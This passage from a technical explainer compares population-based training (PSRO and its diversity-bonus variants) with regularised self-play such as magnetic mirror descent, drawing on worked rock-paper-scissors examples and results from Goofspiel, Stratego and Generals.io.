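The rectified-Nash variant of PSRO is designed to raise this score. Each strategy in the support trains separately, and only against the strategies it beats or ties with. Rock, for example, trains against Rock and Scissors but not Paper. Training Rock against Paper would make it more like Scissors, and training each of the three against the strategy that beats it would make them all more alike.

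Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a method that keeps going after ordinary PSRO stops. In the disc game, the corners of any rock-paper-scissors triangle around the centre can be mixed into a strategy that no other strategy beats, so PSRO cannot improve on it. The rectified variant pushes the three corners outwards, where they win by larger margins. This helps the population exploit weak opponents but doesn't make it harder to beat, because its best mixed strategy was already unbeatable.

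With the same number of oracle calls, the rectified variant produced populations that beat those from self-play and two other versions of PSRO in both Blotto and differentiable Lotto. But Balduzzi and colleagues also describe how the method can fail by filling the population with narrow specialists if every agent has a specific weakness that no other agent shares.

The rectified variant of PSRO can also miss a better strategy. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a game with Rock, Paper, Scissors and a fourth strategy, X, that beats each of them by 2/5. Once the population contains the first three, Rock trains against Rock and Scissors. X averages 2/5 against that pair, but Rock itself averages ½, so the oracle returns Rock again. The same happens for Paper and Scissors, so the population never adds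 X. Ordinary PSRO finds X at once, because X is the only strategy that gains against the even mixture of the other three. AlphaStar's exploiters took the opposite approach to the rectified variant by training on the main agents' weaknesses.

### Counting different rows

Perez Nieves and colleagues replaced effective diversity with a score that includes every strategy, even those outside the equilibrium. It comes from determinantal point processes, a way of drawing random subsets that favours dissimilar items. If *M* is the payoff table and *L* = *MM*ᵀ, the probability of drawing a subset is proportional to the determinant of the part of *L* that belongs to it. This determinant is the squared volume of the box that the subset's rows span. Similar rows span a flat box, so they rarely come up together. The score is the average number of strategies drawn, or expected cardinality:

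Tr(*I* − (*L* + *I*)⁻¹) = Σ *λᵢ*/(1 + *λᵢ*),

where the *λᵢ* are the eigenvalues of *L*. In one of their examples, two strategies with rows at right angles score 1, and adding a third that resembles them raises the score only to 1.21.

The oracle then maximises the new strategy's payoff against the opponents' mixture plus this score multiplied by a weight τ. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested the method on 28 payoff tables from the 2020 spinning-top study. They report that it did at least as well as other versions of PSRO and brought exploitability close to zero in almost all the games. On the AlphaStar table, it reached that level with fewer than 50 of the 888 agents.

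That number fits a game with a narrow top, where a few strong strategies are enough for a safe mixture. But the oracle only searched a finished table, as in the 2020 learning curves, so the result doesn't show that a bonus helps reinforcement learning discover new StarCraft strategies.

### Behaviour and results together

Two strategies can make different moves and still get the same results. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, therefore use two bonuses. Behavioural diversity compares how often the new strategy and the current equilibrium mixture reach each situation and make each move there, when both play the opponents' equilibrium. Response diversity is the squared distance from the new strategy's row **a** to the nearest point of the gamescape:

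min over **β** of ‖*M*ᵀ**β** − **a**‖²,

where **β** is a list of mixing probabilities.

Exact frequencies are impractical to calculate in a large game, so Liu and colleagues train one neural network to predict the outputs of another, fixed network on situations and moves from earlier play. The predictions are least accurate for unfamiliar situations and moves, and they use the size of the error as the behavioural bonus.

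One test of both bonuses used an artificial game in which each player chooses a point on a plane with several hills. Being near the middle of a hill helps against every opponent, but points on different hills also beat one another in cycles.

| Method | Exploitability | Guaranteed payoff of the population |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.547 | −0.546 |
| Rectified-Nash PSRO | 0.549 | −0.546 |
| Parallel PSRO, no bonus | 0.132 | −0.125 |
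| Parallel PSRO, response bonus | 0.138 | −0.124 |
| Parallel PSRO, behavioural bonus | 0.411 | −0.126 |
| Parallel PSRO, both bonuses | 0.133 | −0.122 |
| Expected cardinality | 0.132 | −0.123 |

The big improvement came from training several new strategies in parallel. Adding both bonuses left exploitability unchanged within the margin of error and improved the guaranteed payoff by only 0.003, even though Liu and colleagues had tuned their weights extensively. Adding only the behavioural bonus tripled exploitability.

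In a full 11-a-side football simulation, the method with both bonuses had the best goal difference against the built-in teams and won about 60% of games against the other methods. This is better evidence that variety can help in a complicated game, but it measures average strength rather than exploitability, which would have been too hard to compute in the simulation.

### Population exploitability

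The last column of the table matters because the exploitability of a population's equilibrium can be misleading. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one player has Rock, Paper and Scissors, and the opponent's population contains only Rock. In the equilibrium between these populations, the first player plays only Paper, which is as exploitable as possible, even though that player could mix all three strategies safely.

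*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead measures population exploitability. In a symmetric game, this is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture that the population can form. It can't rise when the population grows, and it is zero exactly when the population can form an equilibrium of the whole game.

We can compare it with the diversity scores in the original five-strategy game, where Top beats every other strategy and Bottom loses to every other strategy. Suppose a population already contains Rock, Paper and Scissors. The example isn't from any of the papers, but the values below follow from the published formulas.

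| Strategy added | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Squared distance from the gamescape | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1.5 | n/a | 1 |
| Second Scissors | 1/3 | 1.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Top | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Adding Top solves the game, but effective diversity drops to zero because the equilibrium no longer needs a mixture. Top and Bottom get the same value on each of the next two scores. Reversing all of a strategy's results doesn't change its expected cardinality, and the rows for Top and Bottom lie equally far from the triangle, on opposite sides.

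The oracle's objective also includes the payoff, which favours Top. But Top may be much harder to find than a strategy that loses to everyone in a new way. If the oracle has found only Bottom and a second Scissors, it prefers Bottom whenever the weight τ on expected cardinality is above 0.75. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar risk in their own method. The response bonus leads towards worse results from a bad starting point, so they apply it only after training on the payoff and the behavioural bonus.

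### A larger gamescape with no benefit

Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower population exploitability. In their main example, both players can choose Rock, Paper or Scissors, but the first player also has a strong version of each that beats the ordinary version instead of tying with it.

The first player's population is Scissors, Strong Rock and Strong Paper. The second player's is Rock, Paper and an even mixture of the two. The first player can add either Strong Scissors or an even mixture of Rock and Strong Rock:

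| | Rock | Paper | Half Rock, half Paper | Scissors (not stored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong Rock | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong Paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: Strong Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate: half Rock, half Strong Rock | ½ | −1 | −¼ | 1 |

Strong Scissors has the same results as Scissors against the stored opponents, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. The mixed candidate enlarges the gamescape because it loses to Paper and to the half-and-half opponent in a combination that the population couldn't produce before. A method that rewards a larger gamescape would choose the mixed candidate.

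With the current population, the first player can guarantee an average payoff of 1/5 against any opponent by playing Scissors and Strong Rock 40% of the time each and Strong Paper 20%. Adding the mixed candidate doesn't change this, but adding Strong Scissors lets the first player use the three strong strategies equally often, which raises the average to 1/3, the highest possible guarantee in this game. The gamescape can't show this benefit because no stored opponent plays Scissors.

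The mixed candidate doesn't make the population weaker, since the first player can ignore it. However, it requires a training run and, if the population size is fixed, takes up a place.

### Measuring difference in the strategies themselves

Yao and colleagues propose to reward distance from the policy hull, the set of all mixed strategies that the population can form. The oracle maximises

*u*(π, σ) + λ min over π′ in the hull of E[KL(π(*s*) ‖ π′(*s*))],

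where *u*(π, σ) is the new strategy's payoff against the opponents' mixture and λ sets the weight of the bonus. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two strategies choose their moves with the same probabilities in situation *s* and grows as the probabilities move apart. The average is over situations that come up when the new strategy plays the opponents' mixture. Finding the nearest mixture exactly would be slow, so in practice the method samples mixtures from the hull and uses the closest.

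If population A's policy hull contains population B's, then A's population exploitability is no higher than B's. Enlarging the gamescape does not guarantee this. Yao and colleagues also prove that their method, PSD-PSRO, can stop only at an equilibrium of the whole game.

However, the guarantee doesn't help to choose between two candidates when neither resulting hull contains the other. In the example with strong strategies, ordinary Rock is as far from the first player's hull as Strong Scissors is, under any distance that treats the pure strategies alike. But ordinary Rock is useless, since it never does better than Strong Rock. Similarly, in the five-strategy game, Top and Bottom are equally far from the mixtures of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Measuring moves instead of results solves the problem of missing opponents but doesn't identify which differences are useful.

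The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. On the AlphaStar table and in Leduc poker, a small poker game with six cards, PSD-PSRO reached lower exploitability and lower population exploitability than the other methods tested. In Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards at the same time to win point cards, it beat all three of its rivals with eight point cards:

| | Win rate of PSD-PSRO | Win rate of plain PSRO |
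|---|---|---|
| Against plain PSRO | 57.8% | n/a |
| Against parallel PSRO | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| Against rectified-Nash PSRO | 64.2% | 61.3% |

Rectified-Nash PSRO, the only other diversity-driven method in this comparison, lost to every other method, including plain PSRO. In Leduc poker and Goofspiel, Yao and colleagues didn't compare their method with expected cardinality or with the combined bonuses, because the first couldn't scale to reinforcement learning and code for the second wasn't available for complex games. So they tested the advantage of policy-space diversity over these two methods only on simpler games. The best λ also differed from game to game, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

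### Selecting for exploitability directly

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use population exploitability itself to decide what to add. Each round of their method, Global PSRO, has two phases:

1. Draw a pool of mixtures of the current population, most of them at random, and train a response to each. One neural network learns all the responses, with the mixture as part of its input.
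2. For each response, estimate how exploitable the population would be after adding it. Add the response with the lowest estimate, along with the attacker trained to make that estimate.

Zhang and colleagues motivate this with a worst case for PSRO, which normally chooses its training mixture using only results within the population. They prove that for any rule that does this and any number of strategies *N*, there is a game in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all *N* strategies first.

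The proof builds a game in which each new strategy beats all the earlier ones, and the oracle finds them in order from worst to best. Progress is slow because the learner always takes the smallest step up. A lack of variety at one level cannot be the cause, because the game has no cycles.

In the main experiments, all methods had the same number of game steps for training, including the steps that Global PSRO spends on estimating exploitability. Zhang and colleagues combined both plain PSRO and PSD-PSRO with four rules for choosing the training mixture, which makes it possible to see what the diversity bonus adds. The numbers are estimates of population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs:

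| Rule for the training mixture | Plain, 76.8 million steps | With bonus, 76.8 million | Plain, 153.6 million | With bonus, 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| AlphaRank, based on which strategies beat which | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics, a simulated evolution | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Equal weights | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

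Halfway through training, the bonus hadn't helped under any of the rules. By the end, it clearly helped with equal weights and with simulated evolution, but the differences for the other two rules were smaller than the variation between runs. A learner that spends its early training on unusual strategies may benefit only later, so which method looks better can depend on how long training lasts.

Global PSRO reached 0.056 halfway through and 0.046 at the end, less than a third of the best result with the diversity bonus. With 57.6 million steps, it was about as hard to exploit as the best version of PSD-PSRO with 153.6 million. Sharing one network among all the strategies explains part of the gain. NeuPL, an earlier method that also does this, reached 0.132 with its best rule.

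When Zhang and colleagues added a diversity bonus to the candidates in Global PSRO, results improved most in Leduc poker, while gains in the other games were small or inconsistent. Performance fell sharply when they selected a candidate at random from the varied pool, and also when the pool contained only the response to the usual mixture, so the method needs both a range of candidates and a good way to choose among them.

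Global PSRO selects populations with a trained attacker, and the Goofspiel results come from another trained attacker with a larger budget. If both attackers missed the same weaknesses, the final populations would look harder to beat than they are. KataGo's history shows how much a learned opponent can miss. In the smaller games, where exact values are available, Global PSRO still did better than the alternatives in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker, plain PSRO with the equilibrium rule was about as good or slightly better.

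### Covering the current level

The argument for populations requires only enough variety to stop a learner from changing strategy without getting stronger. A population that contains a whole Nash cluster already has enough for the next step. Adding weaker strategies doesn't help if everything that beats the cluster also beats them.

Suppose the population in the five-strategy game has only Rock and Paper. Its equilibrium is to play Paper, so the next strategy can be Scissors or Top. Adding Bottom doesn't change these options, because the equilibrium is still Paper. Adding Scissors instead completes the cycle, so the next strategy can only be Top.

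At this stage, the older diversity scores work well. Adding Scissors raises effective diversity from 0 to 1/3, while adding Bottom leaves it at 0. The squared distance from the gamescape is 4.5 for Scissors and 1 for Bottom. Once the cycle is complete, these scores no longer favour the stronger strategy. Adding Top lowers effective diversity, and the distance is the same for Top and Bottom.

Population exploitability has the opposite weakness. It is 1 for Bottom alone, for Rock and Paper, and for the complete cycle, because Top wins every game against all of them. Selecting only for lower population exploitability therefore gives no reason to complete the cycle, even though completing it forces the next strategy to be Top. In games with less one-sided results, population exploitability can fall gradually, as it did in Goofspiel, but it may still undervalue a strategy whose main use is to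 block a sideways move.

The AlphaStar table would allow a more direct test of coverage. Researchers could sort its 888 agents into Nash clusters and, after each addition to a population, count how many agents from the same or a worse cluster still gain against the population's equilibrium. If a diversity bonus lowered this count faster than plain PSRO does, it would supply the kind of diversity that the spinning-top argument requires, even if the population looked less varied by the other scores.

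## The case that a single agent in self-play is enough

Some of the strongest game-playing programs learn without a stored pool of opponents. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against its own latest version, with no league or exploiters. It started from random play and went on to beat a leading program in each game.

AlphaZero searches before every move, and its network learns to predict what the search will choose. The search tries moves for both sides, including replies the network would rarely pick, so a trick that works only against the network's habits often fails during training. It also helps that both players see everything. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is then enough to choose the move that leads to the best position.

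Czarnecki and colleagues can explain this success too, since they count search among the advantages that let an agent start high on the spinning top, where it needs few opponents. Games with hidden information are a harder test for self-play because in most of them every predictable strategy has a weakness, so a learner that keeps correcting the weakness of its latest version can cycle through the same strategies.

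### Damping the cycle in rock-paper-scissors

In the earlier examples, self-play jumped from one pure strategy to another. A learner can instead keep a probability for each option and adjust all of them a little at a time. In a simple version, the new probability of option *a* is proportional to

π(*a*) × e^(η*q*(*a*)),

where π(*a*) is the old probability, *q*(*a*) is the option's average payoff against the current strategy, and η is the step size.

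The earlier player who favours rock starts at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Against this player, rock scores 0, paper ¼ and scissors −¼, so with η = 1 one step changes the probabilities to 49%, 32% and 19%. As paper becomes more common, scissors starts to score well, and then rock does. If the steps were infinitely small, the product of the three probabilities would stay constant, and the strategy would travel around the even mixture in a closed loop. With larger steps, the product falls at every step, so the strategy spirals outward.

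Supporters of self-play see this as a fault in the learning rule. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a remedy called magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced in 2023. The new strategy is the π′ that maximises

E[*q*(*a*)] − α KL(π′ ‖ ρ) − (1/η) KL(π′ ‖ π).

The first term is the average payoff when π′ chooses the options. The second is a penalty for straying from a reference strategy ρ, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section, and the third keeps the step small. Without the second term, this is the simple rule above. With it, the new probabilities are proportional to

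[π(*a*) × ρ(*a*)^(αη) × e^(η*q*(*a*))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

If the reference is the even mixture, η = 1 and α = ½, we do the same calculation as before and then raise each result to the power ⅔, which pulls the probabilities closer together. The first step now gives 44%, 33% and 23%. The table continues both calculations, with the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors in per cent:

| Steps | No penalty | Exploitability | With penalty | Exploitability |
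|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 32 / 53 / 15 | 0.21 | 33 / 40 / 27 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 9 / 51 / 40 | 0.42 | 30 / 35 / 35 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 14 / 10 / 76 | 0.65 | 33 / 32 / 35 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 66 / 3 / 31 | 0.35 | 34 / 33 / 33 | 0.01 |

Both learners go round the even mixture in roughly 12 steps, but only the one with the penalty gets closer to it.

The penalty has to be large enough for the step size. Near the even mixture, a step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²/3), and the penalty then divides the distance by 1 + αη. With the values in the table, each step multiplies the distance by 1.155/1.5, or 0.77. With α = 0.1 the factor would be 1.05, and the strategy would still spiral outwards. Halving the step size as well would lower the factor to 0.99, and the strategy would spiral inwards very slowly.

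### Removing the bias

Here the reference strategy happens to be the equilibrium. Usually it isn't, and the penalty then pulls the learner away from the equilibrium.

We can see this by adding the "forfeit" option, which loses to the other three. When the learner plays those three equally often, forfeit always scores 1 less than each of them. When the learner settles, forfeit is therefore e^(−1/α) times as likely as each of the others. With α = ½ and an even reference over all four options, the learner still forfeits 4.3% of the time.

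One remedy is to lower α. Setting it to ¼ reduces the share of forfeits to 0.6%. Another is to keep α at ½ but replace the reference with the strategy the learner has settled on. This also reduces forfeits to 0.6%, and repeating the step reduces them to 0.08%. DeepMind's Stratego program replaced the reference, and a later program by Sokota and colleagues lowered the penalty.

### Two Stratego programs

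In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the game. Its training method, regularised Nash dynamics, builds the penalty into the rewards, trains until the strategy roughly settles, then makes that strategy the new reference and repeats. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon website and beat existing Stratego bots almost every time.

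DeepNash won 42 of the 50 Gravon games that Perolat and colleagues counted. Sokota and colleagues argue that this record overstates its strength, because most strong players had already left Gravon and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on DeepNash, expected it to do very well at a World Championship. In demonstration games at the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

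Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, did much better. In 2025 it won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom a veteran of every world championship since 1997 calls the best Stratego player ever. The games took place over three weeks so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to that year's World Championship.

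Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, on 16 H100 graphics chips for a week and four more for four days. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based partly on a DeepNash developer's recollection of how long training took. DeepNash also needed about 5.5 billion games, compared with 163 million for Ataraxos. The two programs have never played each other because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works.

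Ataraxos starts training with a strong penalty and large updates, and gradually reduces both. The reference strategy for its moves picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. Reducing the penalty too slowly left the program weak. When the penalty fell too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable, learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

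Ataraxos also searches during a match. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move against many such guesses, using its own strategy for both sides. It then applies one more magnetic mirror descent-style update to the current decision. Part of that update keeps the choice close to what the first network would have played. Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, but without this constraint it lowered the rating to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the unconstrained search relied on quirks of its simulated opponent, which was a copy of the program itself.

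### A comparison with PSRO

Winning matches doesn't show how a program would do against its worst possible opponent, so Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games with millions of decision situations. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the others are variants of Tic-Tac-Toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

The comparison covered seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of moves that worked well, and all three learned by self-play with a bonus for keeping their play random. The other four included PSRO and R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash. Each algorithm was run with 50 sets of hyperparameters per game, and the best five sets were run again with new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

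The three general methods did about equally well, and none of the other four outperformed them. PSRO did especially badly. In the four board games, its median exploitability was 0.99 or 1, so a perfect opponent would win nearly every game. Only the best tenth of its settings got below a cutoff that ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 across the games. Magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 and 0.20 in two of these games, though by an approximate measure.

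The study may also explain why self-play had a bad reputation. The best weights for the randomness bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in common software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who used those defaults would have seen self-play go wrong much as it does in the left half of the rock-paper-scissors table.

The result is weaker evidence about populations in general. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, not its many successors, and they warn that 10 million steps may not be enough for some methods. Training each new PSRO strategy for longer within the same budget made the results worse. Their PSRO also used a different learner, a deep Q-network, which normally picks the move with the highest estimated value, so each new strategy was close to deterministic, while the self-play agents could randomise. Because the comparison changes both the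 opponents and the learner, we can't tell how much of PSRO's poor result came from using a population.

PSRO's few successes support the same conclusion. PSRO sometimes reached an exact equilibrium in ordinary Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins.

### Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) extends self-play to Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which two armies grow and fight on a grid that each player sees only in part. The agent played only against the current version of itself and received a reward only for winning. Training took seven days on four graphics chips.

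The agent was first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two highest-rated human players, 189–67 and 32–18. The 32–18 result is much less conclusive, since an equal player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

The agent won 22 of 23 games against an earlier bot that had trained with a population of three models, and lost the other to a connection failure. But the earlier bot also had a different network and a far slower simulator, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the population. Straka and colleagues also had to start training with the two bases a few squares apart, because a beginner almost never captures the enemy base by accident.

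### Where the two sides disagree

The theorems that favour populations assume deterministic strategies and an oracle that can return any strategy that wins, which is why self-play could miss Top forever in the five-strategy game. A learner that adjusts its probabilities based on payoffs doesn't have this problem. Suppose it plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, and Top once in a million games. Top scores 1 more than each of the others, so with η = 1 every step multiplies the odds of playing Top by e, or about 2.7. After 14 steps the learner plays Top more than half the time, with no penalty and no stored opponents.

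This example assumes that the learner can measure how well Top does. In a large game, an agent that never tries the right moves can't reinforce them, so it may not discover better strategies. Regularisation also helps here, because it keeps the agent trying unlikely moves for longer, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the right sequence of thirty good moves.

A mixed strategy can also combine many styles. In Kuhn poker, six probabilities are enough to reproduce the average results of any mixture of a player's 64 pure strategies. Theorem 3 guarantees progress only if a population has a separate member for every pure strategy in a Nash cluster, whereas a single network can play all of them with some probability. But the theorem doesn't apply to that network, because doing well against a mixture on average is easier than beating every strategy in it.

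### A population under another name?

A critic might say that regularised self-play has a population hidden inside it. For magnetic mirror descent we can check this by writing out where the current probabilities come from. With an even reference, and leaving aside the starting strategy, the logarithm of each option's probability is, up to a constant,

η(*w* *q*₁ + *w*² *q*₂ + *w*³ *q*₃ + …), with *w* = 1/(1 + αη),

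where *q*₁ is the option's payoff against the previous version of the strategy, *q*₂ its payoff against the version before that, and so on.

So the learner does respond to a blend of its past opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors example, *w* is ⅔, and each version counts two thirds as much as the next. Without the penalty, *w* is 1, so all past versions count equally and their total weight grows with every step. The learner then responds more and more sharply until it overshoots. The penalty limits the total weight to 1/α. This damps the cycle by making the learner forget older opponents and respond less sharply, so the reference strategy isn't a substitute for a longer memory.

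This memory needs no extra storage in a one-shot game, because the current probabilities already contain it. A neural network holds it less reliably, because learning about one situation can change its play in others. AlphaStar's self-play agents, for example, often lost to their toughest past version.

Averaging over past play is much closer to using a population. Fictitious play, an older method, trains each new strategy against the average of all earlier ones, and its final product is the average. Rudolph and colleagues explain that playing the average means picking a past version at random before each game and using it until the game ends. This can work even when the strategies keep cycling. In the calculation without a penalty, the first 12 strategies have exploitabilities between 0.21 and 0.65, but their average, which plays rock 27%, paper 33% and scissors 40% of the time, has an exploitability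 of only 0.07.

Straka and colleagues instead average the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. From update 4,000 on, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one, which means winning about 59% of their games. They suggest that the averaged network keeps skills against opponents that the latest one no longer faces. But averaging weights is different from averaging strategies. If one network always plays rock and another always plays paper, a network with the average of their weights won't necessarily play each half the time. In Ataraxos, the same kind of averaging mostly made results vary less between training runs.

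Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, propose something in between. They score each strategy by its results against both the current opponents and a "marker", a benchmark strategy that they replace only occasionally. Unlike the reference in magnetic mirror descent, the marker is an opponent, so this is a real population with one very long-lived member. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the marker method came about as close to the equilibrium as PSRO, while fictitious play and a stabilised gradient method got closer. In a version with 1,000 options, PSRO finished about ten times closer than the marker method, and the gradient method hardly moved from its starting point. Damping alone may therefore be slow when there are many options.

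### The population side's reply

Magnetic mirror descent is proven to converge in two-player zero-sum games when payoffs are exact and steps are small enough. With a fixed penalty, it converges to the biased strategy rather than the true equilibrium. No such proof covers a neural network that learns Stratego from sampled games. PSRO's guarantee also depends on a perfect oracle, so neither approach has a guarantee that holds in practice.

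A more worrying problem is that self-play can fail without anyone noticing. Attackers found ways to beat Go programs that were trained by self-play and were far stronger than any human. Those attackers trained for thousands of games or more, whereas Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos. The best Generals.io player had 256 games and won about a quarter of them. The replays are public, so someone could check whether those wins became more frequent over time or relied on one repeated trick.

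Populations may also be more useful where good strategies are hard to discover. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 partly by playing against past versions of itself, and it received detailed extra rewards. Success in large games like Stratego and Generals.io doesn't show that self-play would have found everything AlphaStar's exploiters found in StarCraft.

Zhang and colleagues add that a population method may be slow simply because it chooses opponents badly. In some of the worst-case games from the previous section, a different rule for choosing them would finish after at most five additions, even with 100 strategies. That rule needs information about the full game that nobody would have in practice, but it shows that the delay doesn't have to come from the population itself.

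### A fair comparison

To settle the matter, researchers would have to give every method the same network, the same regularised learning rule and the same amount of tuning. Only the opponents would differ: the current version alone, the current version plus random past ones, a PSRO mixture, or a league with exploiters. The budget would have to include the games PSRO plays to fill in its payoff table and those exploiters use for training. Each method should also run with and without weight averaging, which takes almost no extra computation and whose effect could otherwise be mistaken for a benefit of the opponents.

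Researchers could make exact measurements in Rudolph and colleagues' five games, training for well beyond 10 million steps in case populations need longer to show a benefit. In Stratego and Generals.io, they would have to train more than one kind of new attacker against each finished agent, using several different amounts of compute.

If cycling is only a fault of the learning rule, training against stored opponents should make almost no difference once the penalty is well tuned. If populations also help discover strategies, their advantage should be small in the five small games and larger in games where a beginner rarely wins by chance.
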